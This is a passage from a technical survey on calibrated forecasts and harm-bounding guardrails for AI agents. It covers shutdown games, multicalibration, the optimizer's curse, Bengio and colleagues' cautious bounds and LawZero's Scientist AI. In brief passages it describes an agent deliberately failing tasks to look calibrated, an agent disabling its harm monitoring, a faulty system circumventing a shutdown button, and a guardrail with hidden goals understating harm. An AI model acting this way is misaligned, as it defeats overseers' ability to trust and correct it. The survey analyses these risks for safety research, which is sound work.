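Neth's remaining objection is that an AI system may not value learning at all. The off-switch theorem resembles Good's 1967 theorem that free information never lowers the expected utility of an agent that is certain to update by conditionalization, the standard rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may prefer not to learn, because evidence can be misleading. An agent that uses ranges of probabilities instead of single numbers may also avoid information. Conditionalization is computationally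 intractable in general, so a realistic system can at best approximate it. Neth argues that if an agent gives any probability to updating incorrectly, maximising expected utility will require it to refuse free information in some situation. Bad updating would tend to show up as miscalibration, but an agent with well-calibrated probabilities could still refuse to learn for any of these reasons.

Some later designs give the agent other reasons to defer. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), which includes the off-switch game as a special case, the incentive to ask comes from learned rewards rather than from uncertainty about what the human wants. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives the agent a small set of separate utilities and proves that these make it accept correction and shutdown in an adapted version of Garber and colleagues' game. Carey prefers a shutdown module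 small enough for programmers to verify, which works even if the system's prior or reward function is wrong. In Carey's game, hard-coding obedience to the shutdown order restored a positive expected reward of 0.9, but the gain disappeared when the faulty system could find a way around the button.

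## The view that calibration is too weak

Calibrated forecasts leave an agent with no swap regret, but critics think this guarantee is too weak. Forecasts that are accurate on average can still miss a dangerous action, and accurate advice can mislead the person who takes it. An agent that picks the action with the highest estimated utility tends to pick one whose utility it has overestimated. A record of past actions contains little evidence about actions the agent has never taken. Researchers have proposed a stronger condition than calibration for each of these problems, but each condition requires information that a developer may not have.

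### Calibration within groups

Suppose a guardrail estimates the probability of harm for 1,000 proposed actions. Of these, 900 only read files and never cause harm, while 100 delete files and 20 of those cause harm. If the guardrail assigns 2% to every action, it is perfectly calibrated. With a blocking threshold of 5% it lets through all 20 harmful deletions, and with a threshold of 1% it blocks everything.

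Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, notes that the same is true of any forecast that always equals the base rate. Noarov and colleagues point out that calibration can fail among cases that share a feature the decision maker could have seen. Here that feature is the type of action. A forecast of 2% is too high for reads and far too low for deletions, 20% of which cause harm.

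Multicalibration is calibration within many groups at once, which may overlap. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, proposed it as a protection against discrimination. They were worried about lenders that give every member of a poor community the community's average chance of repaying a loan. Such forecasts are calibrated, but they hurt the members who are likely to repay. For a collection $\mathcal{C}$ of groups and a tolerance $\alpha$, the condition is

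$$\bigl|\Pr(Y=1 \mid \hat p = v,\; x \in S) - v\bigr| \le \alpha \quad \text{for every group } S \in \mathcal{C} \text{ and every stated value } v$$

where $x$ is the case at hand. The full definition allows a small share of exceptions. With reads and deletions as the groups and no tolerance for error, the guardrail must state 0% for reads, and its ratings for deletions must average 20%. If it states 20% for every deletion, a threshold of 5% blocks the deletions and nothing else.

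The guarantee covers only the groups in the collection. If 50 of the deleted files have backups and all the harm comes from the other 50, a guardrail that gives every deletion a 20% chance of harm still meets the condition, provided the collection doesn't separate files with backups from those without. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues would include every group that a simple computation can pick out in advance, such as all cases that share four given attributes. They leave out groups that can be identified only afterwards, since nobody can forecast accurately for "the dry days" before knowing which days are dry.

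Their algorithm looks for a group and a stated value where the forecasts are off, shifts those forecasts by the error, and repeats. If those cases make up a share $m$ of the total and the error is $\delta$, the shift lowers the Brier score by $m\delta^2$. The process therefore has to end, and the final forecasts are at least as accurate as the original ones. In the guardrail example, the score falls from 0.0196 to 0.016. The amount of data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but it rises steeply as the groups become rarer, which is a serious limit if the dangerous actions are unusual.

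### Calibration for a stated decision

A developer who knows what the forecasts are for can ask for accuracy only where the decision needs it. Decision calibration requires that, for every decision problem in a stated set and every action $a$,

$$\mathbb{E}[\,Y \mid r(\hat p) = a\,] = \mathbb{E}[\,\hat p \mid r(\hat p) = a\,]$$

where $r(\hat p)$ is the action that an agent takes when it trusts the forecast. Consider again the agent that gains 1 from success and loses 4 from failure, and so attempts any task it rates above 80%. It rates half its tasks at 85% and half at 95%, but the real success rates are the other way round. The agent is not calibrated. It is decision calibrated for this problem, though, because it attempts every task, expects 90% to succeed and sees 90% succeed. Its average utility is 0.5, as it expected.

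Decision calibration for one set of stakes does not protect the agent at another. If the utility of failure changes to −9, the threshold for attempting a task rises to 90%. The agent then attempts only the tasks it rates at 95%, of which 85% succeed. It expects an average utility of +0.5 per task but gets −0.5.

Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, introduced decision calibration and proved two guarantees for any decision problem in the stated set. The decision maker's average loss equals the loss it computed from the forecasts, and it could not have done better by using the decision rule suited to another problem in the set. They weakened calibration mainly because the full version becomes exponentially harder to achieve as the number of possible outcomes grows, for example when a forecast covers dozens of skin diseases. Decision calibration avoids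 this difficulty for decision makers with a limited number of actions.

Zhao and colleagues also show that an ordinary test of confidence, which checks that a classifier is right 90% of the time when its top answer has 90% confidence, is equivalent to decision calibration for only one narrow kind of choice: accepting the answer or declining to give one. Suppose a classifier gives each mole in a group a 90% chance of being harmless, a 1% chance of being melanoma and a 9% chance of being something minor. If 90% of the moles are harmless and the other 10% are melanomas, the classifier passes the test. But a doctor who relies on it and orders a biopsy only when the risk of melanoma exceeds 5% would miss every melanoma.

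*Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues, 2025) strengthens the case for decision calibration. It considers a cautious decision maker who knows only that the forecasts meet some partial form of calibration, and who chooses the policy with the highest expected utility in the worst case consistent with that knowledge. The best policy is to ignore the forecasts if they meet no calibration condition, but to trust them if they are decision calibrated, just as it would be under full calibration.

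Decision calibration has its own limitations. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) shows that it can require too much computation when there are many possible outcomes, even for a choice between two actions. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions*, note that most results assume losses that are linear in the predicted quantity, which excludes, for instance, an investor who penalises extreme losses more heavily. They extend the method to such losses, but only for decision makers who usually, rather than always, take the action that looks best. Like ordinary calibration, decision calibration gives no guarantee about an individual decision, as Zhao and colleagues warn.

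### When calibrated advice misleads

People often combine a forecast with their own knowledge, as the human does when a robot asks for approval in the off-switch game. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, NeurIPS 2023) proves that perfect calibration can be inadequate in such cases.

In their causal model, each case has some features that the classifier uses and others that only the person sees. The person forms a level of confidence $H$ that the answer is yes, and the classifier states a probability $B$. The person then makes a yes-or-no decision from $H$, $B$ and some chance influences, and receives a utility that depends on the decision and the true answer. The theorem concerns situations that meet three conditions:

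- A decision that matches the answer is worth more than one that doesn't, except that a "no" may be worth the same either way.
- The classifier is perfectly calibrated.
- The answer is yes at least as often when the person is more confident.

In infinitely many such situations, every monotone policy does worse than the best policy. A policy is monotone if more confidence, from the person or the classifier, never changes the decision from yes to no. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez regard monotonicity as part of using confidence rationally.

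Their proof uses six equally likely combinations of confidence levels. In an illustration of the proof, a doctor decides whether to treat patients, and scores 1 for treating someone who would benefit or for not treating someone who wouldn't. The table gives invented figures for the share of patients who would benefit.

| Doctor's confidence | Classifier states 40% | Classifier states 50% | Classifier states 80% |
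|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | – | – |
| Middle | 20% | 80% | – |
| High | 80% | 20% | 80% |

Each column averages to the stated probability, so the classifier is calibrated. The doctor's confidence is informative too, since 20%, 50% and 60% of patients benefit at its three levels. The best policy is to treat in the three cells marked 80%, which is right 80% of the time. But when the stated probability is 50%, this means treating if the doctor is moderately confident and not treating if the doctor is highly confident. The best monotone policy involves treating in both cases and is right 70% of the time.

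A better classifier may not solve the problem. The theorem holds even if the classifier outputs the exact probability given all its inputs, because the person's confidence also depends on information outside those inputs.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez propose alignment as a remedy. Alignment requires that when the person's and the classifier's confidence are both at least as high in one group of cases as in another, the event is at least as frequent there, up to a tolerance $\alpha$. Some monotone policy then comes within $2.5\alpha$ of the best policy, if a right decision scores 1 and a wrong decision scores 0. Multicalibration across the person's confidence levels is enough to produce alignment. In the example, a classifier calibrated separately for low, middle and high confidence could state 20% or 80% in each case, and a doctor who treated everyone above 50% would be right 80% of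 the time. The doctor would have to record a judgement before seeing the classifier's answer.

The experimental support is modest. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez analysed 15,063 judgements that 471 people made about art periods, sarcasm, cities and incomes with an AI system's advice. People with advice had a higher AUROC than the system alone only on cities, where alignment was best, and the difference was small (0.847 against 0.844). The system's ECE was also lowest on cities, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of alignment from that of ordinary calibration. The data came from an earlier study that did not vary alignment within a single task, and Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez themselves advise caution.

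### The optimizer's curse

An agent that compares many actions and takes the one with the highest estimated value tends to pick an action it has overestimated. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, illustrate this with three options whose true values are all zero. The estimate of each option is unbiased, with a normally distributed error of standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so the decision maker overestimates the chosen option by an average of 0.85. With ten options, the average overestimate rises to 1.54.

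A short proof in Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse* (2019) covers the general case. Let $\mu_i$ be the true value of option $i$ and $V_i$ its estimate. Let $i^*$ be the option with the highest estimate and $j$ the option that is really best. Then $V_{i^*} \ge V_j$ and $\mu_{i^*} \le \mu_j$, so

$$V_{i^*} - \mu_{i^*} \;\ge\; V_j - \mu_j$$

The right-hand side averages zero because the estimates are unbiased. The average disappointment on the left therefore cannot be negative.

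Disappointment shrinks when one option is clearly better than the rest, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. In a correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) consider three options with true values of −1, 0 and 1. The decision maker picks the best option 73% of the time and is disappointed by 0.54 on average, rather than the 0.22 given in the original paper.

The curse inflates the estimated value of the chosen option, but the decision may still be right, as Gelman (2026) stresses in a blog post also called *The optimizer's curse*. In the three-option example, no other choice would have done better. However, an inflated estimate can make an agent act when it should do nothing, and it undermines any safety argument that relies on the agent's forecast of its own results.

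Smith and Winkler's solution is to treat the estimates as noisy evidence and combine them with a prior, using Bayes' rule. The agent then ranks options by their posterior means, $m_i = \mathbb{E}[\mu_i \mid V_1, \dots, V_n]$. The difference lies in what is held fixed. An unbiased estimate is right on average for given true values, but the agent doesn't know those values, and which option it chooses depends on the errors. Once all the estimates are fixed, the choice is fixed too, so

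$$\mathbb{E}[\,\mu_{i^*} - m_{i^*} \mid V_1, \dots, V_n\,] = 0$$

where $i^*$ is now the option with the highest posterior mean. Averaged over many decisions, the disappointment is zero.

An agent must use all its estimates together. Suppose it has two plans that depend on the same server, so either both succeed or both fail, with equal probability. It checks each plan with a separate test that is right 80% of the time, and rates the plan's chance of success at 80% or 20% accordingly. The ratings for each plan are calibrated. The agent then adopts a plan rated at 80%, if there is one. When both tests are favourable, which happens 34% of the time, the plan succeeds in 94% of cases. When the tests disagree, which happens 32% of the time, it succeeds in only half. Overall, the adopted plans succeed 73% of the time. If success gains 1 and failure loses 3, the agent expects +0.2 from each adopted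 plan but gets about −0.09 on average. An agent that combined both tests would act only when both were favourable, and would gain about 0.76 on average each time it acted.

The correction also depends on the prior. Suppose the true values of the three options vary from one decision to the next, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the errors are as before. The highest estimate now averages 1.20 and the chosen option's true value averages 0.60, so the agent should halve every estimate. An agent that believes the true values have a standard deviation of 2 will instead multiply each estimate by 0.8, so it will expect 0.96 on average but still get 0.60. The agent's prior has to match the distribution of true values across the decisions it faces, and its model of the errors also has to be right. For example, positive correlation between the errors reduces the curse.

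A good prior can change the agent's choice as well as its forecast. Suppose the prior again has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An estimate of 1.5 with an error standard deviation of 2 shrinks to 0.3, while an estimate of 1.0 with an error standard deviation of 0.5 shrinks only to 0.8, so the agent should prefer the option with the lower original estimate.

Ben-Haim asks where the required distributions are supposed to come from. A reader of the blog post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, which recommends the Bayesian solution, objects in a comment that the revised estimates still rest on earlier ones and may only mask old mistakes. An agent can learn a prior from past decisions, but its records cover the results of the options it chose, which were not a random sample.

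### Actions the agent has not taken

Suppose an agent has used one tool 1,000 times, giving it a 90% chance of success each time, and has succeeded 900 times. It also gives a new tool a 90% chance, though the real rate is 50%. Its reliability diagram is perfect because the diagram includes only forecasts whose outcomes have been observed, and the agent hasn't yet used the new tool. If success is worth 1.1 with the new tool and 1 with the old one, the agent switches, expecting 0.99 per task, and gets 0.55 on average. The opposite error can last much longer, because an agent that gives an excellent new tool a 30% chance may never try it and so never discover the mistake.

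A model of what would have happened does not necessarily solve this problem. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) surveys 55 papers in *Management Science* that reported gains from data-driven decisions. All but two estimated the gain with a model, and 35 used the same model to choose the decisions and to evaluate them. The papers commonly defended their models as accurate or stable, and some cited calibration.

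One of their examples translates into a machine whose output rises steadily with speed, reaches 100 units at 99% of full speed and then drops to zero at full speed. An analyst tries speeds at random and fits a straight line through the origin to the results. The line's typical error is only about 6 units, but its highest prediction is 99.5 units at full speed, where the machine produces nothing. The line is badly wrong only above 99% of full speed, but choosing the speed with the highest predicted output selects a speed in that range.

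In another example, the model can represent the truth but has too little data about one option. Nearly all refugees in a record went to city B, and some had a trait that helps people find work anywhere. The data don't show whether the trait helps everywhere or only in B, so the model attributes part of the trait's effect to each explanation. It then recommends sending people with the trait to B and predicts a gain, although the choice of city makes no difference. Refitting the model on separate data produces the same error.

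Bastani and colleagues tested the problem at a realistic scale, with simulated refugees for whom no assignment could improve employment. Models that met the usual standards of accuracy and calibration still estimated gains of around 60%. Published estimates for real refugees range from 22% to 75%. The simulation doesn't prove that those estimates are wrong. One of the research teams has begun checking its results with a method that avoids the problem.

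That method is to choose some actions at random and learn only from cases where the random choice matched the policy under test. If $\pi(x_i)$ is the action the policy would take in case $i$, $a_i$ the action actually taken, $e_i$ the known probability of taking it, and $u_i$ the result, the estimate is

$$\hat{V}(\pi) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\mathbf{1}[a_i = \pi(x_i)]}{e_i}\, u_i$$

Dividing by $e_i$ corrects for the cases in which the choices did not match. An agent that tried its new tool on a random 5% of 1,000 tasks would see about 50 results, enough to tell a 50% success rate from a 90% one. With many possible actions, each gets few trials and the estimate becomes very noisy. The method is also unusable where safety matters most, since no developer would let an agent take a possibly catastrophic action one time in twenty to improve its forecasts.

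### Forecasts that change the outcome

Simeone's analysis assumes that the agent cannot change the environment it is forecasting. Without that assumption, even a perfectly calibrated forecast can lead to a bad result. Suppose a bank has a 10% chance of failing if an influential forecaster puts the risk at 30% or less, and a 95% chance if the forecast is higher, because customers then withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10% and 95% are both calibrated, so calibration gives no reason to prefer the one that makes the bank likely to survive. The 95% forecast even has the better expected Brier score (0.0475 against 0.09), because the outcome is then easier to predict.

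In other cases no forecast is right. For example, an app might announce the chance of a jam on a road. If it announces 50% or more, drivers avoid the road and the chance falls to 20%. If it announces less than 50%, they crowd onto the road and the chance rises to 80%. Every number the app can announce will be wrong. Foster and Vohra's method of drawing forecasts at random does not help, because it requires that the outcome not depend on the draw, and these drivers see the number before they choose a route.

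An agent that forecasts its own success can also make the forecast true. For tasks it could complete 95% of the time, it could state a 70% chance of success and deliberately fail often enough to be perfectly calibrated. Using the Brier score would not fix this, because an agent that states 0% and always fails gets a perfect score.

The best reply is to treat announcing a forecast as an action with its own consequences. For the bank, this means comparing what happens after each possible announcement and choosing the one with the better result, which is 10%. A developer can test predictions of these consequences by randomly withholding some forecasts, but this has the same limits as any other experiment with dangerous actions.

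### Calibration as a standard for belief

Philosophers and statisticians have also questioned whether calibration is the right test of a belief. Dawid's 1982 paper *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* proved that a coherent forecaster who learns each outcome before making the next forecast must be certain of being calibrated in the long run. For example, a forecaster who is sure that a coin is fair and another who is sure that it lands heads 90% of the time will each give probability 1 to being calibrated over endless tosses. If the coin lands heads 70% of the time, both are wrong, and neither will ever change the forecast. Dawid thought this result damaging to the theory of coherence, since it means that a coherent forecaster cannot doubt its own calibration.

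Oakes's *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (1985) proved that no prior can guarantee calibrated forecasts for every sequence of events. A prior and the past outcomes determine the next forecast, so an adversary could always choose outcomes that make the forecasts miscalibrated. The forecaster assigns such a sequence almost no probability. For example, a forecaster that always states a 60% chance of rain gives 100 dry days in a row a probability of about $10^{-40}$. Calibration therefore depends on the environment as well as the forecaster. A developer can reply that an agent needs to be calibrated only in the conditions where people will use it, but that reply requires evidence about those conditions.

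Seidenfeld's 1985 paper *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules* concluded from Dawid's theorem that if all coherent forecasters are sure of their own long-run calibration, calibration gives none of them a reason to prefer one coherent opinion to another. But an outsider who sees a record of 700 heads in 1,000 tosses can tell that both of the coin's forecasters were wrong.

But an outsider has only a finite record, and Seidenfeld argued that scoring calibration over a short run rewards hedging. Suppose a forecaster believes that rain has a 90% chance on five of the next ten days and a 10% chance on the other five. If it reports these beliefs, the calibration term in Murphy's decomposition, where lower is better, has an expected value of 0.018, because the frequency of rain over five days rarely matches 90% or 10% closely. If it reports 50% every day, the expected value falls to 0.009,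 so it improves its calibration score by hiding what it knows. The full Brier score removes this incentive, since the expected score is 0.09 for the honest forecasts and 0.25 for the hedged ones.

Seidenfeld also objected to calibration tests that ignore how the questions are connected. An agent may give each of 100 tasks a 90% chance of success when all of them depend on the same server. It will then succeed on all 100 or on none, so the results amount to a single observation for checking calibration. Its reliability diagram will suggest underconfidence if the tasks succeed and extreme overconfidence if they fail, even if 90% was right.

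## The view that cautious bounds can replace calibrated probabilities

A guardrail can keep people safe without accurate estimates, as long as it never underestimates harm. Suppose it blocks every action that it rates above a 5% chance of harm. If it rates an action at 20% and the real chance is 8%, it still correctly blocks the action. Supporters of cautious bounds would therefore put an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of estimating it accurately. Such a limit can cover actions that nobody has tried, where past results are no help. But the best-developed bounds rely on a probability distribution that no computer can calculate exactly for a realistic world. Once a neural network estimates that distribution, much of the need for calibration returns.

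### The cautious but plausible theory

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) considers a set of competing theories of the world, one of which is correct, though nobody knows which. Averaging the theories' estimates of harm may give too low a result, because the correct theory may be outnumbered by theories that predict less harm. The highest estimate cannot be lower than the correct one. But some theories fit the evidence better than others, so the guardrail should give less weight to a theory that predicts severe harm if the data count against it.

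In the formal version, a theory $\tau$ gives a probability to everything the system might observe. It also gives a probability of harm, written $H=1$, in each context $x$, such as a proposed action in the current situation. The prior $P(\tau)$ is the weight a theory has before any data come in. After data $D$, Bayes' rule gives its posterior:

$$P(\tau \mid D) = \frac{P(\tau)\,P_\tau(D)}{\sum_{\tau'} P(\tau')\,P_{\tau'}(D)}$$

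where $P_\tau(D)$ is the probability that theory $\tau$ gave to the data. An expected-utility maximiser would average the theories' estimates of harm, weighted by their posteriors. This average is called the posterior predictive probability. The cautious method picks out a single theory,

$$\tilde\tau = \arg\max_{\tau}\; P(\tau \mid D)\,P(H=1 \mid x, \tau)$$

and uses its estimate. A theory scores well here by fitting the data and by predicting harm, so $\tilde\tau$ is cautious but still plausible.

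### The bound for independent data

Let $\tau^*$ be the true theory. Bengio and colleagues assume that it has some prior weight, that the theories are all different and can be listed, and that the observations are independent draws from $\tau^*$. They prove that, after enough observations,

$$P(H=1 \mid x,\tau^*) \;\le\; P(H=1 \mid x,\tilde\tau)$$

The proof is short. With enough data, the true theory ends up with the highest posterior and keeps it. Write $h(\tau)$ for a theory's estimate of harm. From then on,

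$$P(\tau^* \mid D)\,h(\tilde\tau) \;\ge\; P(\tilde\tau \mid D)\,h(\tilde\tau) \;\ge\; P(\tau^* \mid D)\,h(\tau^*)$$

The left inequality holds because no theory has a higher posterior than $\tau^*$, and the right one because $\tilde\tau$ has the largest product. Dividing by $P(\tau^* \mid D)$ gives the bound.

In an invented example, an agent wants to run a database command that sometimes corrupts data. The chance of corruption per run is 1% under one theory, 10% under a second and 40% under a third. The agent has seen ten runs without corruption.

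| Theory | Prior | Chance of ten harmless runs | Posterior | Estimate of harm | Posterior × harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 60% | 90.4% | 83.8% | 1% | 0.0084 |
| Moderate | 30% | 34.9% | 16.1% | 10% | 0.0161 |
| Severe | 10% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 40% | 0.0004 |

The posterior predictive probability of harm is the sum of the last column, about 2.5%. The moderate theory has the largest product, so the cautious estimate is 10%. With a threshold of 5%, a guardrail that uses this average allows the command, and one that uses the cautious theory blocks it. Blocking is right if the moderate theory is true, but if the mild theory is true, the agent cannot use a fairly safe command.

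If the severe theory is true, even 10% is too low. This error could happen with less bad luck than the table suggests, because the moderate theory already has the largest product after one harmless run, which has a 60% chance under the severe theory. The theorem guarantees that such errors eventually stop, but it sets no limit on how long that takes.

The wait can be long when harm is rare. Each observation adds, on average, a fixed amount to the logarithm of the ratio between the true theory's posterior and a rival's. That amount depends on how much the two theories' predictions differ. If the mild theory is true and the moderate theory is the rival, the amount is 0.071 per run, so it takes about 55 runs to multiply the ratio by 50. If the true risk were 0.1% and the rival theory put it at 0.2%, the same increase would take about 13,000 runs.

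### The bound for changing data

An agent's observations are rarely independent, because what it sees depends on what it has done. For this case Bengio and colleagues use a set of plausible theories instead of a single one. They rank the theories from the highest posterior to the lowest, and keep the $n$th theory if

$$P(\tau_n \mid D) \;\ge\; \alpha \sum_{m \le n} P(\tau_m \mid D)$$

where $\alpha$ is a cut-off between 0 and 1. A lower cut-off keeps more theories. Call the resulting set $\mathcal{I}^\alpha$. If $\alpha < \delta P(\tau^*)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

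$$P(H=1 \mid x,\tau^*,D) \;\le\; \max_{\tau \in \mathcal{I}^\alpha} P(H=1 \mid x,\tau,D)$$

at every moment and in every context. No waiting period is needed.

The proof tracks the reciprocal of the true theory's posterior. When the true theory generates the data, this quantity does not rise on average from one observation to the next. A positive quantity with this property has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value, so the true theory's posterior has at most a 5% chance of ever falling below one twentieth of its prior. In general, the chance of it ever falling below $\delta P(\tau^*)$ is at most $\delta$. If it never does, the true theory stays in the set, because $\alpha$ is lower still, and the highest estimate in the set is at least as high as the true one.

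The choice of $\alpha$ determines the bound in the database example:

| Cut-off $\alpha$ | Theories in the set | Bound on harm | Confidence guaranteed, whichever theory is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Mild | 1% | None |
| 0.004 | Mild, moderate | 10% | 96% |
| 0.0005 | All three | 40% | 99.5% |

With a cut-off of 0.004, seven harmless runs in a row are enough to remove the severe theory from the set. If that theory is true, the chance that the first seven runs are all harmless is 2.8%, which is within the 4% that the guarantee allows.

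A weaker version of the theorem does without the set and divides the largest product in the earlier table by $\delta P(\tau^*)$. At 95% confidence, with the severe theory true, this gives a bound of 0.0161 / 0.005, or about 3.2. This bound is useless because a probability cannot exceed 1, which is why the version with the set matters.

### What the bounds need

Both theorems fail if the true theory has no prior weight. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a fair coin and a system that considers only two theories, which favour heads and tails equally strongly. Suppose one theory puts the chance of heads at 70% and the other at 30%. Five more heads than tails make the 70% theory 69 times as probable as its rival, and five more tails than heads do the reverse. The posterior will keep swinging for ever between near-certainty in one wrong theory and near-certainty in the other. This matters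 for safety because if every theory the system considers gives a new tool at most a 10% chance of causing harm, no amount of data will raise the bound above 10%.

The prior weight of the true theory also matters, because a developer has to set $\alpha$ below $\delta P(\tau^*)$ without knowing which theory is true. With a million equally weighted theories and 95% confidence, the cut-off must be below 0.00000005. Adding theories makes it more likely that the truth is among them, but it also forces the developer to take a larger number of frightening theories seriously.

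Some of those theories may stay in the set indefinitely. Suppose two theories agree about everything the agent has seen, but one predicts that an untried tool is harmless and the other that it is catastrophic. Their relative probability stays the same until someone uses the tool. A low cut-off keeps the catastrophic theory in the set, so the guardrail keeps blocking the tool. This gives protection that a calibrated record could not, but it also stops the agent from doing anything new. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution among their open problems and suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour to the agent.

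The data also have to describe harm correctly. Under one theory, $H=1$ might mean that harm occurs, and under another, that the monitoring system records harm. The two theories make the same predictions as long as the monitoring works. If an agent disables it, the data start to fit the theory about records better, and the theory about real harm loses weight. With a low enough cut-off, both theories are very likely to be in the set until the monitoring is disabled. A guardrail could therefore block the first attempt at tampering, provided that tampering counts as harmful under the theory about real harm.

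Finally, the system must compute the posterior correctly, which is easy with three theories but infeasible with every theory that could describe a company's computer network.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the bounds on a bandit, a simulated slot machine with several arms whose payouts the player must learn. Theirs has ten arms, each with a visible list of ten features that are either present or absent. A hidden list determines which features add to the reward. An arm's average reward is the number of those features it has, and each reward also includes random noise. The agent starts by giving the 1,024 possible hidden lists equal probability and updates these probabilities after every reward. It chooses arms with higher expected rewards more often.

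If a reward exceeds a fixed limit, the machine explodes and the episode ends. The limit equals the average reward of the best arm, averaged over many machines, so the most profitable arms are also the most dangerous. An episode lasts at most 25 steps, and it ends early if the guardrail rejects every arm. The researchers compared four guardrails, each of which rejects an arm if its estimated chance of an explosion is above a threshold:

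| Guardrail | Estimate it uses |
|---|---|
| Cheating | The real probability, computed from the hidden list |
| Posterior predictive | The average over all 1,024 lists, weighted by posterior |
| Independent-data bound | The estimate of the single cautious theory $\tilde\tau$ |
| Changing-data bound | The highest estimate in the set $\mathcal{I}^\alpha$ |

Over 10,000 episodes, the agent almost never died with the cheating guardrail when the threshold was strict. At a threshold of 10% it died often, since a 10% risk at each of 25 steps would kill it in 93% of episodes. With the posterior predictive guardrail, the agent also avoided death at strict thresholds and died often at looser ones, and it generally earned less than with the cheating guardrail.

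With $\alpha$ near 0, the changing-data bound rejected almost every arm, so the agent rarely died but got little reward. With $\alpha$ near 1, it rejected few arms and the agent often died. The extra risk increased reward up to a point, but at the 10% threshold early deaths began to reduce it. With intermediate values, the bound performed much like the posterior predictive guardrail, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The independent-data bound was about as cautious as the changing-data bound with a low $\alpha$, although the observations in this experiment were not independent.

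The setting favours the posterior predictive guardrail because the simulation draws each hidden list from the agent's own prior, so the average over lists is calibrated by construction. The experiment therefore measures the downside of caution when calibrated probabilities are available. It does not test an agent with a bad prior, where a cautious bound would help most.

In a further test, the agent picked arms at random, with no guardrail and no explosions, and the researchers checked how often the changing-data bound was at least as high as the real risk. The bound was too high in most cases, even at large values of $\alpha$. The theorem gives no guarantee once $\alpha$ exceeds about 0.001, because each list has a prior of 1/1,024. But the overestimates came from the safer arms, and for arms with a 50% chance of exploding, a large $\alpha$ usually gave an estimate that was too low.

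A cautious bound can hold for most actions and still fail for the dangerous ones, where it is needed. Suppose a guardrail estimates the risk of harm from 100 actions. For 95 of them, the true risk is 1% and the guardrail estimates 3%. For the other five, the true risk is 50% and it estimates 8%. The guardrail overestimates the risk in 95% of cases, but if it blocks only actions with an estimated risk above 10%, it allows all five dangerous ones. A developer who tests a cautious guardrail should check its estimates for dangerous actions separately, as multicalibration checks calibration within groups of cases.

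### LawZero's disinterested predictor

The bounds protect against wrong theories, but they assume that the guardrail reports its estimates honestly. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) addresses the danger that the guardrail has hidden goals and understates harm to pursue them. The paper comes from LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded, and describes a planned system called Scientist AI. Its core is a neural network, the Predictor, which takes a statement $y$ and a context $x$ and returns a probability $Q(y \mid x)$.

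The Predictor $Q$ is trained to match the exact posterior $P_n$, which comes from updating a broad prior on a fixed dataset of $n$ records. The training loss $J$ must be zero when $Q = P_n$ and positive for every other predictor. The dataset records measurements and proofs as facts, but it records most text as claims that someone made, such as "this person said that the Earth is flat". The Predictor must then estimate how likely a claim is to be true as part of explaining why someone made it. This is meant to stop it from imitating people's statements, goals and deceptions.

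Unlike the 2024 bounds, the method uses $P_n$, the weighted average over theories, rather than searching for the most cautious plausible theory. Its caution comes from thresholds, safety margins and the option of withholding answers. Bengio and colleagues define an honest predictor as one that is calibrated, fair and non-strategic, so calibration is one of their aims.

The other main requirement is consequence-invariance, which means that training must never favour a predictor because of the effects its answers would have. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the danger with a Brazilian footballer who predicts that his team will lose the World Cup and then throws the game. Developers therefore may not reward the Predictor for real-world results or use those results to choose between versions of it. They may still train it to predict consequences, including those of its own answers.

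Bengio and colleagues also state the requirement as a symmetry. If future events are relabelled in a way that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged, training should treat a predictor and its relabelled version alike. They illustrate this with a number that moves up or down at random and that the Predictor's forecasts can influence. A predictor with the symmetry cannot steer the number towards 5 from both above and below, because it would have to steer it equally strongly towards −5. It could still steer the number towards 0, which the relabelling leaves unchanged. They concede that the requirement is difficult to test from a system's behaviour. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, an overview from LawZero, add that training requires asking what would happen if the system gave various answers, and that answering such questions accurately remains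 an open problem.

Before releasing an answer $q$, the system uses the Predictor as a guardrail. It computes how much the release would increase the log-odds of a harmful event $H$, compared with giving no answer:

$$\operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid \text{release } q) - \operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid \text{withhold}), \qquad \operatorname{logit} p = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The system withholds an answer if giving it would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a set threshold. In an example from LawZero, a user asks whether a recipe would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that the recipe would work and a 30% chance that releasing that number would cause harm, so the user gets no answer. If the chance of harm without an answer were 5%, answering would raise the log-odds by 2.1, which multiplies the odds by about eight. A rise from one in a million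 to eight in a million would count the same. The rule is therefore sensitive to rare catastrophes, but for these it depends on the ratio of two tiny probabilities, which are very hard to check against results.

### The safety theorem

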